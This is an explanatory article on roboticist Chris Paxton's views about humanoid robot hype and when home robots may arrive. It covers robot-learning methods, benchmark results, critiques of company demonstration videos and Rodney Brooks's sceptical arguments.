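# Chris Paxton on humanoid robot hype and when general-purpose robots will arrive

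## Who Chris Paxton is, and how robot learning changed after 2023

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs. Some companies build humanoids for warehouses and factories, where a robot may do one job all day. Others promise humanoids for the home, where people need a general-purpose robot, meant to do many different tasks in many places. Experienced roboticists disagree about when such a robot will arrive, in some cases by decades.

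Chris Paxton works as a robot-learning researcher and writes about that disagreement on X, on Bluesky and in the Substack newsletter *It Can Think!* Paxton tells readers to infer no more from a robot video than it shows. In late 2025, Paxton also wrote that they were very optimistic about useful home robots arriving within a couple of years.

By Paxton's own account, they finished a PhD at Johns Hopkins University in 2018 on how robots that work beside people can plan their tasks. They then spent four years at NVIDIA's robotics lab in Seattle and two at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research arm. In 2024 Paxton moved to Hello Robot, which makes the Stretch home robot, to lead its AI work. They now work on AI at Agility Robotics.

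Agility sells humanoids to warehouses, so Paxton has a commercial interest in the subject. On 24 June 2026 the company announced a merger with a special-purpose acquisition company, a shell created to take a private business public. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, that the deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion and that the parties planned to complete it by the end of the year. Paxton says that the views in their writing are their own. The conflict of interest is also less direct because Agility's robot, Digit, moves bins and totes on birdlike legs, with grippers for hands, and the company is not marketing it as a household robot. Still, a firm that plans to go public as a humanoid maker benefits when investors grow more optimistic about humanoids in general, which is a reason for caution when Paxton is optimistic about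 the field.

### How people teach a robot

To get a robot to move a cup from the sofa to the kitchen table, an engineer would traditionally write separate programs to spot the cup, plan a route and work out where the fingers go. Many robot-learning groups now start with teleoperation, in which a person does the job by controlling the robot, often at a distance and through a headset. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* (2026) gives a first-hand account of people in China using virtual-reality headsets to make humanoids open fridges, sweep up trash and move pillows. For the cup, the operator would steer the arm to the sofa, close the gripper, travel to the table and let go, while a computer recorded the camera images and every movement. Each recording is called a demonstration, and the operator would then make more with a different cup or with a cushion in the way.

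Tactile sensing, which measures contact and pressure as skin does, is hard to include in demonstrations. In *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* (late 2025), Paxton points out that touch is difficult to relay to the operator, who therefore demonstrates mostly by eye.

Imitation learning trains a robot to copy the recorded demonstrations. Training adjusts a neural network until, given an image of the cup on the sofa, it outputs roughly the movement the operator made at that moment. Errors compound, a well-known weakness of the method that the newsletter Understanding AI describes in a 2026 history of the field. If the gripper comes down a little early and knocks the cup over, the next image shows a scene that hardly any demonstration contained. The network's next movement is then likely to be worse, and the one after that worse again.

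Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error, with a reward for success. It addresses this weakness directly because the robot makes its own mistakes. In November 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence described training robots on their own attempts at making coffee and folding laundry, including attempts where a person stepped in when things went wrong. Paxton shares many researchers' worry that copying people will never make a robot reliable enough for a consumer product, and regards reinforcement learning as at least part of the answer.

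Both methods can start from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Roboticists now build on a kind called a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. If someone asks a robot with a VLA to fetch the cup with the cartoon cat on it, the robot has a fair chance of choosing correctly even if no demonstration included a cartoon cat, because the network learned about cats and cups from text and pictures on the web before anyone connected it to an arm.

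The web has little data on the movements a robot must make. Physical Intelligence spent a year collecting about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first model, π0, and the largest open dataset, ABC-130K, holds 3,500 hours. Language models train on trillions of tokens (units of training data). In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* (2025), Paxton estimated that matching the training data of an older language model would take roughly 70,000 robot-years (one robot-year is one robot collecting data for one year).

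### What a home robot could manage in 2023

In June 2023, a month before the first VLA, *HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) aimed to measure how well a robot could fetch and carry in a home. Paxton, then at Meta, was a co-author.

Their task is a general version of the cup job. The robot starts in a home it has never seen and is told to move a small object from one kind of furniture to another. It has to find the object, pick it up, find the destination and put it down there. Roboticists call a test like this zero-shot when the robot has had no specific training for the place or the object. The furniture was a partial exception, since every category of it had appeared in training.

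The team ran the physical test in a three-room apartment with a Stretch, a $25,000 wheeled robot with one arm. The objects included cups, bowls, stuffed toys and a lemon. The team compared a heuristic version, which relied on a motion planner and simple hand-written rules, with a version that used skills trained by reinforcement learning in simulated homes. Both carried out the job as a fixed sequence of separate skills, and both depended on DETIC, an off-the-shelf object detector, to locate objects such as the cup in the image.

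| Stage reached, as a share of 20 attempts | Heuristic | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Found the object | 70% | 70% |
| Picked it up | 35% | 45% |
| Found the destination | 30% | 30% |
| Placed it there (full success) | 15% | 20% |

The gap between 15% and 20% is a single attempt, which is too small to favor either method. With reinforcement learning, the failures were spread across every stage of the task. The robot found its object 14 times, picked it up 9 times, reached the destination 6 times and finished the job 4 times.

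The simulated trials showed, though, that perception caused many of the failures. The best version completed 14.8% of its tasks when the simulator supplied perfect labels for everything in view, but no version completed more than 0.6% when DETIC did the labelling. Yenamandra and colleagues published these systems as baselines for other labs to beat, so the 20% result shows what a competent team could build in mid-2023 and shows little about the best robot anyone could have built.

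### What RT-2 and its successors added

Google announced RT-2 in July 2023, and Understanding AI calls it the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. A few months earlier, Google had shown PaLM-E, a model that could take an image of a scene and write a command such as "move the blue block to the left", which a second, smaller model carried out. The RT-2 team dropped the smaller model and trained the large one to produce the movements itself. Given a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next, RT-2 returned a short string of numbers, including three for the gripper's position, three for its angle and one for how far to open it. The robot moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, which could happen dozens of times in one task.

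To teach a language model this new kind of output, Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had people teleoperate them for 17 months to record more than 130,000 demonstrations. The resulting robots could handle new objects and work in new kitchens. In one trial, researchers stood a can of Coca-Cola near framed photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did, though she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The advance was that one network now linked the name to the picture and the picture to the motion. HomeRobot's detector could already name unfamiliar objects, but HomeRobot passed results from one component to the next.

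RT-2 was also clumsy. A robot ideally gets new instructions about 50 times a second, but the smallest version of RT-2 produced only about five. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and now runs Physical Intelligence, remembers "huge, huge excitement" at the Taylor Swift trial but, in the same interview, calls it a "pretty pathetic demonstration" of what robots could do.

Physical Intelligence has since worked on these shortcomings. Its models generate up to 50 movements at once, which removes much of the jerkiness. In *π0.5* (April 2025), Black, Brown and colleagues presented a VLA for use in homes it had not seen, and trained it to break a request like "clean up the kitchen" into steps such as picking up the blue cup and placing it in the sink. Memory took longer to improve, and Paxton complained in late 2025 that VLAs were bad at any task requiring even a very short memory. The company's more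 recent models combine earlier camera images with the current one, so that they don't lose track of a cup when the arm passes in front of it, and they keep a written summary of what they have done so far. π0.7, from April 2026, also generates pictures of what the robot's cameras should show once the next step is complete.

Other approaches may replace the VLA. NVIDIA's DreamZero, described in February 2026, learns by predicting the next frame of video together with the robot's next action, and some researchers expect that approach to win. Eric Jang, a roboticist who used to work at the humanoid company 1X, wrote in 2026 that general language models can now perform robotics tasks zero-shot, and that companies such as Robocurve are starting to use them directly for manipulation.

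In the undated post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton names two papers as defining the current period, and neither is RT-2. One introduced ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed system for teleoperation. The other introduced UMI, which lets a person record demonstrations with a handheld gripper and without a robot. By this account, the big change was that demonstrations became inexpensive to collect. That is compatible with a history that starts with RT-2, since a VLA is of little use without demonstrations to train on. But starting with data collection is typical of Paxton, who thinks data will solve robotics and stresses that this will happen "eventually."

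It is hard to say how much all this has changed the 20% figure. Physical Intelligence's espresso-making video of November 2025 is far smoother than Google's Coke can demonstration of July 2023. But the video comes from the company that built the system, and it does not repeat HomeRobot's test.

### Paxton's outlook from 2024 to 2026

The earliest dated statement of Paxton's outlook found so far is from 1 April 2024. In *Embodied AI at Hello Robot*, a post announcing the move to a new employer, Paxton (2024) reported being "increasingly convinced" that people could build home assistants that are cheap, useful and safe. The post cites HomeRobot and the "substantial" progress on similar problems since, but gives no year for when such assistants might arrive.

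That October, Paxton (2024) discussed on X what a home robot must know to respond to a request like "check to see if the dog has enough food". Paxton wrote that end-to-end models, which are single networks that turn camera images into movement, were not doing this yet. Paxton saw three main options: a large vision-language model that looks up stored information, a detailed 3D representation of the home, or a graph of the objects in it.

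By late 2025 Paxton had attached a rough date to his optimism. The technical emphasis had also moved towards VLAs, demonstrations gathered in customers' homes and reinforcement learning, although he still expected a new robot to begin by mapping the house. The evidence does not show that he abandoned his earlier views, since the October 2024 post is about the information a robot has and the 2025 post is mostly about what its hands can do. There is also no documented change of mind about when home robots will come, because HomeRobot reported results without a forecast and the 2024 posts express confidence without a date.

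Paxton's posts are less consistent on a narrower point, the value of deployment data. In late 2025 Paxton wrote that deploying robots at scale was the clearest route to the right data. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, undated but online by July 2026, argues that most deployments cannot scale because they need large specialised support teams, and that their data is almost certainly worth less than people think. This may be a correction, or it may equally be an older doubt carried further, since Paxton had already complained in the 2025 data estimate that robots repeating one task in one factory produce very little useful data.

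Paxton was still hopeful in his newsletter, *It Can Think!*, in the summer of 2026. The directory Reletter counts 87 issues, including *Approaching Robotics Hardware Takeoff* and *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*. The hardware post opens with the World Humanoid Games in Beijing, where Paxton found the results "at times, comical".

### The companies and the sceptics

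1X, a Norwegian-American startup, opened pre-orders for its $20,000 home humanoid, NEO, on 28 October 2025. Paxton describes it as the first humanoid for general-purpose assistance to be offered for pre-order. Figure, a competitor, has also designed its Figure 03 for homes. Jang's writing shows the confidence behind such products. Jang (2024), in *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)*, noted that many AI researchers still thought general-purpose robotics was decades away, but argued that it would seem to arrive overnight, as ChatGPT had. Jang (2026), in *Leaving 1X*, remained sure that house robots would "soon" be as common as air conditioners and cars.

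Rodney Brooks, one of the best-known living roboticists, predicts that the dexterity of deployed humanoids will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also argues that the technologies that reshaped the world's economy, from sailing ships to shipping containers, each took more than 50 years of continuous use at scale. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, is cautious for a more practical reason. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, he explains that even with a stereo camera, a robot cannot really build a map of where everything is in space, a problem closely related to the one HomeRobot had.

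Paxton is closer to the companies on timing, and rejects Brooks's argument that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity. But Paxton can sound more sceptical about the machines now on sale, writing at NEO's launch that it would be slow, would break, and would probably break a few of its owner's things too.

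## How Paxton judges robot demonstrations

In the same late-2025 post that expresses optimism about home robots, Paxton gives a rule for watching robot demonstrations: "The robot can do what you see it do, and literally nothing else." Paxton says viewers who see a robot load a dishwasher should not assume it can load a different model, or that a robot folding t-shirts can also fold a sweatshirt.

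People don't need to be judged this strictly, because someone who can load one dishwasher knows what the racks are for and can load nearly any other. But a robot that learned by imitation has copied movements made around particular objects, and it may have no useful response to a rack that slides differently. Folding a sweatshirt, which is thicker than a t-shirt and has long sleeves and often a hood, takes grips and movements that the t-shirt demonstrations may never have included. The robot might manage anyway, but viewers can't tell from the video.

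A robot's human shape makes this mistake easier to make. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Paxton's employer Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica for *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who watch a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer can. Hurst added that many startups "prey on that" to raise money. Hurst is not a neutral source, since Agility announced its own stock-market deal less than three weeks after the article appeared, but the warning applies equally to Agility's robot.

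### What a video can hide

In a video, a teleoperated robot looks much like an autonomous one when the person with the headset is out of frame. Between the two is what the newsletter article *Inside the Robot Mind* calls guided autonomy. A person with a tablet tells the robot which station to visit or when to retry, while the robot keeps its balance and sometimes chooses its own grip. According to the article, the signs of full autonomy are pauses, slow movements and second attempts at a grasp. Editors can disguise the slowness by speeding up the footage. One clip of a Unitree humanoid doing factory work runs at double speed.

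The setting can also mislead, because a team can practice for weeks in one kitchen with the same plates and then film there. When Paxton estimated how much data a general robot would need, they ruled out even laboratories as a source because they are too "simplified and clean". That also makes laboratories poor places to test whether a robot can work in a home.

Demonstration videos can also leave out failed attempts. In the physical HomeRobot trials of 2023, the better version finished 4 jobs out of 20, and a team could have published a video of just one of those four. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One clean take is therefore very weak evidence that a robot would work reliably for a household that bought it.

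Nikita Rudin, another roboticist, described a more skeptical approach on The TWIML AI Podcast. Rudin thinks of the easiest way to produce what a demonstration shows and assumes that the team typically did it that way. Paxton's rule is only that viewers shouldn't credit the robot with abilities the video doesn't show, so they don't have to guess how the team produced the demonstration.

### 1X's NEO

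Paxton called the launch of 1X's NEO "a real landmark", admired the robot's soft, light design and called its $20,000 price incredibly low. Paxton also acknowledged that human operators controlled the robot in large parts of the launch videos and that many viewers felt betrayed. 1X was open about the robot being unfinished. Eric Jang, then at the company, called it "a product that is early for its time" and told buyers to expect mistakes.

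Customers who pre-ordered NEO could pay the full price or rent it for $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). The advertised chores included unloading the dishwasher and watering plants, but when Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the robot, it did none of its tasks autonomously.

Paxton recommends Stern's video as "very grounded and transparent". In it, NEO spends five minutes trying to load three items into a dishwasher. That is 100 seconds per item, so a 20-item load would take about 33 minutes at the same pace. This estimate is rough because NEO may have spent some of the five minutes on things it does only once per load. By Paxton's own rule, we also can't assume that NEO could load 20 items at all.

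A person controlled the robot during the test, so the five minutes reflect the robot's body, the remote link and the operator's skill. They do not measure how well 1X's software would load a dishwasher. The software could be slower than the operator or, with enough training, faster.

Paxton does take teleoperated footage seriously as evidence about hardware. In the same post, they discuss a robot from the Chinese startup Sharpa that dealt blackjack at a robotics conference in Hangzhou in 2025. Paxton says a person was operating it but still concludes that it is "obviously capable of some impressive feats of dexterity". That is a fair reading, and it applies to NEO too. If an operator can get a plate into the rack with NEO's hands, the hands are not what prevents the robot from doing it alone. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, an article in the trade publication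 The Robot Report, Crowe (2025) likewise credited NEO with strong manipulation and teleoperation skills.

But a buyer wants the chore done without a stranger looking through the robot's cameras. 1X offers remote help, which it calls "Expert Mode", partly so that NEO can learn to do without it. Nobody could tell from the launch footage whether that will work. By March 2026, *RoboPapers*, the podcast Paxton runs with Michael Cho, had devoted an episode to 1X's world model, a network used to choose NEO's actions based on what video models have learned from footage of people. The episode notes present the model as a solution to the variety of homes, but they also call zero-shot work across many tasks "a real challenge".

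### Figure 03

Paxton reviewed Figure's robot, Figure 03, before writing about NEO. They praised it as steady progress, but found its navigation and whole-body control behind the state of the art and thought the settings looked "too canned". Whole-body control means coordinating the legs, torso and arms so that a robot can step, lean and reach in one movement. Without it, a robot tends to walk up to a table, stop and then use its arms, which is a handicap in a cramped kitchen.

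Figure launched the robot with a long list of specifications. Each palm has a camera, so the robot can still see when its hand is inside a cabinet, and the fingertips can detect a force of three grams. The first production line was meant to build up to 12,000 robots a year. These details are reasons to expect better demonstrations later, but they don't show what the robot can already do.

Figure's descriptions of its own work also called for caution. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, boasted that a "fleet" of Figure robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, until sometime in March, a robot had only practiced picking up and placing parts during off-hours. A single robot then began doing the same limited task in live production. Even an honest video of that robot could not have shown viewers how many others were in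 use.

Figure has since worked on the weakness that Paxton identified. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single neural network that connects all the robot's sensors to all its motors. A learned controller for balance and movement runs beneath it. Figure trained this controller on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In the accompanying dishwasher video, the robot nudges the door up with its foot to close it, which is the kind of coordination Paxton found lacking. Figure believes the dishwasher task is the longest and most complex that a humanoid has completed autonomously. The video partly answers Paxton's complaint about whole-body control. It does less to answer his complaint about canned settings, because it shows a single dishwasher, which is his own example of what not to generalize from.

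In May 2026, Figure streamed its humanoids sorting packages for days. According to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, the company had planned an eight-hour run but kept going. After 24 hours, the robots had sorted more than 28,000 packages, roughly one every three seconds. Adcock reported "zero failures".

Viewers saw some mistakes, though. According to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, pointed to packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the conveyor. She was impressed by the length of the run but thought the machines still looked like a "science project". Adcock's claim makes sense only if a failure means a stoppage, not a badly placed package.

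A long livestream is much better evidence than an edited clip, since the company cannot throw away the bad takes. It does not rule out a hidden operator, though. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) noted that many viewers suspected one and that Adcock publicly addressed the suggestion. The job was also very narrow, so under Paxton's rule the stream is good evidence that Figure's robots can keep sorting packages at that conveyor, but it provides no evidence about whether they can do laundry.

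### Tesla's Optimus

Paxton has commented favorably on Optimus. In the 2025 data estimate, they wrote that it is possible to teach robots "just from human data" and pointed readers to an "impressive video from Tesla". Tesla's video from that May showed Optimus putting trash in a bin, tearing a paper towel from a roll, vacuuming and stirring a pot, according to Quartz.

A video of a robot stirring a pot can't show what the robot learned from, so viewers had to rely on Milan Kovac, who then led Optimus engineering. Kovac (2025), in *Having Optimus learn straight from internet videos*, claimed that Tesla could now transfer "a big chunk of the learning" from human videos to the robots. Those videos were filmed in first person, and learning from ordinary internet footage, which usually shows people from the outside, was still a goal. Kovac compared the method with using teleoperated robot data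 "alone", which suggests that Tesla was still using some. So Paxton's "just from human data" is a stronger claim than Kovac made, and stronger than the clip could support.

The use of human operators has been the main issue with Tesla's public robot appearances, which neither that estimate nor the NEO post discusses. At the company's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and mingled with guests. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) later reported that people had helped operate them. Tesla had not advertised this, although at least one guest heard a robot's speaker announce that a human was assisting it.

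In December 2025, an Optimus robot handing out water bottles in Miami knocked some over, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Online viewers thought the gesture looked like an operator pulling off a headset. Nobody outside Tesla knows what happened, and the company did not respond to questions for *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Elon Musk has insisted that other appearances, including a kung fu routine at a film premiere, involved no remote control. Even if he is right about the kung fu, the routine would be little evidence that Optimus can do housework.

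### Unitree's dancing and fighting robots

The Chinese company Unitree makes the best-known videos of this type. Dozens of its G1 humanoids performed synchronized kung fu on Chinese national television at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala. In the NEO post, Paxton mentions the G1 only as an example of a robot that can be dangerous near people. The closest thing to a verdict on the acrobatics is in the notes to an April 2026 episode of Paxton and Cho's podcast. Cho hosted that episode with Jiafei Duan. The notes call the videos "incredible" but say the behaviors usually come from "individual, highly specialized policies". A policy is the trained network that chooses the robot's movements, so a robot may need one network for a backflip and another for a dance.

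*Inside the Robot Mind* explains how the robot learns kung fu. Unitree records a human expert's movements with motion capture. A simulated copy of the robot learns to imitate them, and reinforcement learning then refines the movements until the real robot can perform the routine without falling. Keeping a 77-pound machine upright through a spinning kick is difficult engineering, but the robot does not look for an opponent or decide to kick. Unitree described the performance as "fully autonomous", which may be accurate in the sense that nobody was steering. Gizmodo objected that the claim rested only on the company's word and that "autonomous" could mean several things.

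To clear a table, a robot has to find each cup, judge how to hold it, notice when it slips, and put its hand in exactly the right place. Paxton's employer, Agility Robotics, argues in *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, an undated and unsigned company post, that most controllers built for movements like dancing can't place a hand that precisely. This is partly because they are trained on recordings of human motion, which contain many examples of hands in common positions and few at the edges of a robot's reach. Agility instead trained the controller for its robot Digit on hand positions drawn at random from the whole space the robot can reach. Agility benefits from this argument because it sells a robot for lifting things, not dancing, but the gap in the data is a real technical problem.

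Body control is still relevant to housework. The April episode was about OmniXtreme, a system that performs many extreme movements with one policy. Another episode that month covered SONIC, a motion-tracking controller that can take commands from a VLA, so that the VLA sets where the hands go and the controller keeps the robot standing. Better acrobatics may therefore mean a better base for a household robot, though a kung fu video doesn't show that anyone has built the rest of that robot.

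### From single clips to a trend

Paxton's rule fits awkwardly with his forecast. In the NEO post, just before stating the rule, he expresses optimism that NEO will succeed "given the time". Just after it, he observes that robots are increasingly out in the real world "doing a wide range of tasks". If each video is evidence only of what it shows, how can many of them together support a prediction about robots in ordinary homes?

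The two positions are compatible because the rule is about what one machine can do today and the forecast is about what later machines will do. Someone can refuse to believe that a robot folds sweatshirts and still notice that robots fold t-shirts far better than they did three years ago. Besides promotional clips, Paxton cites Dyna Robotics' t-shirt folding, which ran live during a conference talk, and research papers that report success rates of up to 100% on particular tasks. Much of Paxton's optimism comes from the judgment that the tools for adapting a robot to a new home already exist and mainly need refinement.

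However, a trend made of selected clips is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost every company publishes its best take, so the errors run in the same direction and don't cancel out. If ten companies were filming robots a few years ago and a hundred are filming now, the best clip of the year will improve even if the typical robot doesn't. Teams also get better at choosing tasks that look good on camera. Live demonstrations and independent tests are less prone to this problem, but in the independent test Paxton's post includes, Stern's, a person did the work.

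The trend supports Paxton's view that robots are improving. It gives much less support to a date as near as "the next couple of years", because a useful home robot has to handle dishwashers and sweatshirts that did not appear in any video. An uncut recording from a home the company did not choose, with an outsider setting the chores and counting the failures, would be more persuasive.

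## Where Paxton disagrees with the sceptics

Rodney Brooks made the most detailed case against a date as near as Paxton's in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. At least a dozen people asked Paxton about it. Paxton called it "a great read" but disagreed, and replied in the post about the NEO launch. In that post, Paxton also addressed Khurram Javed's objection, made on a blog, about how much homes differ, and Paxton's own worry about imitation learning.

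### Brooks's argument

Brooks begins with humanoid companies' promise of a robot that can take over any manual job without anyone rearranging the workplace. Such a robot would need hands about as good as a person's, and progress on hands has been slow. Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT in 1961, yet the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close. No one has built jointed fingers with the strength and working life that industry needs.

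The companies hope to get past this with end-to-end learning, in which a network learns to map input directly to output. It has worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks's central point is that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that suited learning. Speech systems cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split them into frequency bands, using methods that go back to the telephone network. Image systems are structured so that they can recognize a cat in any corner of the picture, and language models start from word fragments. All of this built on older technology for recording sounds, pictures and words for other people. Nobody has developed anything similar for touch, so nobody knows what a good recording of it would contain.

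Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's lab at Umeå University to show how much touch matters. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numb, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long, although she can still see what she is doing and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

Brooks also thinks the companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. A typical policy maps current sensor readings to the robot's current action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) stood by both claims for the next ten years. He was less sure of his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

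The success of language models counts against Brooks's argument. Researchers long expected a machine to need some experience of the world before it could master language, but these models became fluent without any, which Brooks admits surprised him. So the lack of a sense doesn't prove that a machine can't learn a skill. But people write down a great deal of what they know about the world, while a video of someone opening a jar shows very little of how hard they grip. Brooks also has a commercial stake. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it bothers making them when humanoids are coming.

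### Touch

When Brooks wrote the essay, Figure had announced that it would teach its humanoids from first-person video of people, and Tesla was reportedly moving to video from cameras that its workers wear. Neither method records touch. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson lists related problems with teleoperation: operators get no force feedback at the wrists, have only crude control of the fingers, and work to a precision of perhaps one to three centimeters. Holson adds that these problems matter little for folding towels and t-shirts, because the operator can see whether the gripper has hold of the cloth. That may be one reason laundry is so common in robot demonstrations.

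Paxton replies that "everyone knows this". Figure 03 has tactile sensors in its hands. NEO doesn't appear to have any, but it moves its joints by pulling on tendons, and the force on a tendon is a strong clue to whether the hand has grasped something. Cameras in the hand can provide some of the same information, for example by showing when an object deforms. Paxton concedes that teleoperators can't feel what the robot touches, but points out that its sensors still record the contact.

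This answers only part of Brooks's objection. A sensor in Figure 03's fingertip adds no touch data to a video of a human hand, so it helps only if Figure also trains on touch data from its own robots. On tendons, Brooks told a reader in the comments that some of the sensing has to be in the skin that makes contact, not just in the motors. He told another that he doesn't object to adding other kinds of sensor, only to the plan to rely on ordinary cameras. He and Paxton therefore agree that touch is useful but disagree about how soon companies will make good use of it.

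Evidence from 2026 suggests that robots can do more without touch than Brooks's essay implies. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a model that senses the world through cameras and the positions of the robot's joints, and controls simple two-finger grippers. It can make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt inside out, peel vegetables and slice a zucchini about as well as models that Physical Intelligence tuned for each task separately. But none of these chores is like finding the right object by feel in the pocket of a bag, Brooks's example of something a machine without touch can't do.

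### Safety around people

Paxton finds safety a much stronger argument than touch for keeping humanoids out of homes. Brooks explains that a walking humanoid balances by using powerful motors to pump energy into its legs. If it falls anyway, the legs can fly out and hit anything nearby. A fall that looks harmless in a small robot is much more dangerous in a large one. When a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass goes up eightfold (2³), and so does the energy its limbs carry at a given speed. It also falls from twice the height, so the energy of the fall goes up about sixteenfold. Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size humanoid while it walks.

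Paxton expects home robots to be lighter and perhaps shorter. NEO weighs 66 pounds, and Paxton says its tendon drives can't produce the sudden jolt that makes Unitree's G1 so dangerous when it goes wrong. Figure is also reducing its robot's weight and covering it in cloth and foam. The rest of the safety has to come from careful behavior, such as watching out for stairs and learning to fall safely. But the G1 is only 11 pounds heavier than NEO, so if NEO is much safer, its tendon drives and soft body must account for most of the difference.

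In January 2026, Brooks answered that light robots are also weak. They can't carry much or steady an elderly person who is getting out of bed, although companies often cite elder care as a reason to build humanoids. This weakness is a problem for a robot carer, but much less so for a robot that clears the table. Brooks also notes that industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but any two-legged robot has to balance, so it may fall on someone if it loses power.

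Paxton's employer, Agility, is trying a different approach with Digit 5, which it unveiled on 15 September 2026 and designed to work near people without the barriers that earlier versions needed. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down when necessary to avoid a collision. Sitting makes sense for a robot that might otherwise fall over. NEO's safety depends largely on its being light and soft, but Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds, up from about 35, so the people around it have to trust its sensors and software.

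A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility, called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks, who had once been far too close to a Digit when it fell, doubted it would arrive that soon. Agility presented such a robot about a year after the essay appeared. That counts in Paxton's favor, though a launch doesn't show that the robot is safe in use. Claims Journal cautions that humanoids with legs are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

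Digit 5 is also for industry, where the people nearby are trained adults, while a home may have a toddler. Aaron Prather of the standards organization ASTM International told the Deccan Herald that with robots entering homes, "we're in new territory".

### The variety of homes

Javed, as Paxton quotes him, objects that every household has some dishes that aren't dishwasher-safe. These differ between homes and change over time, so a robot can't learn them in advance from other people's kitchens.

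Like the sceptics, Paxton doubts that robots will do useful work in a new home without being trained there first, but argues that they don't have to. In Paxton's plan, the owner first shows the robot around while it builds a map, much as Amazon's Astro robot does. If the robot then struggles with a chore, the owner can teach it using a virtual-reality headset, or one of 1X's remote operators can use "Expert Mode" to record the few demonstrations it needs for that home. Paxton expects 1X to tune a separate model for each robot, at least at first. Paxton considers the privacy risk minimal compared with hiring a cleaning service, though cleaners don't usually record the inside of the house.

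Demonstrations are a good way to teach a robot about a stiff drawer, but for Javed's dishes the robot needs to know a fact about a particular pan, and the easiest way to give it that fact is to tell it. Ai and colleagues showed that spoken coaching can work. A person talked a robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time, although the task was absent from its robot training data. The team then trained a higher-level model on those instructions, without anyone having to teleoperate the robot, and it did the task by itself about as well as it had with the coach. This looks easier for owners than either of Paxton's options, although someone still has to run the extra training, and may have to repeat it when the household buys new pans.

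The same work supports Paxton's low expectations of zero-shot performance. π0.7 followed instructions far better than its predecessors when the team tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. But its success rate, often above 90% on tasks from its training, falls to between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. At 80%, a robot given five such chores a day would fail at one of them on average. The true rates for unfamiliar tasks may be lower, because the training data is so large that the researchers can't be certain which tasks are new.

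Robots also have to get around the house. Brooks points out that a four-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar home, climb the stairs and open doors with handles they have never seen. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids could not do this, and that their dances and somersaults were rehearsed moves on hard floors. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 can drive a robot through a door, but that robot has wheels and the task was in π0.7's training data. A humanoid with Paxton's map would know where the stairs are but would still need to be able to climb them.

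### Whether imitation is reliable enough

Paxton himself worries about the reliability of imitation learning, and housework is a hard test of it because chores have many steps. If a chore has 20 independent steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete all 20 about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 90% per step, that falls to about 12% (0.9²⁰).

Paxton supports reinforcement learning with the example of a Dyna Robotics robot that folded t-shirts zero-shot, in a setting it had never seen. Paxton doesn't say how many shirts it folded or how many times it failed, but the research papers Paxton cites have better numbers.

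*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HiL-SERL. A robot arm usually starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practices, with a person briefly taking over when it goes wrong. A separate network judges whether each attempt succeeded. The team trained 12 tasks one at a time, including plugging a memory card into a computer, fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. After training that usually took one to two and a half hours, the robots succeeded in all 100 test trials of every task, while imitation learning averaged a 49.7% success rate. The team also combined three of the trained skills to assemble an IKEA shelf. This worked in 10 out of 10 attempts, compared with 1 out of 10 for imitation learning.

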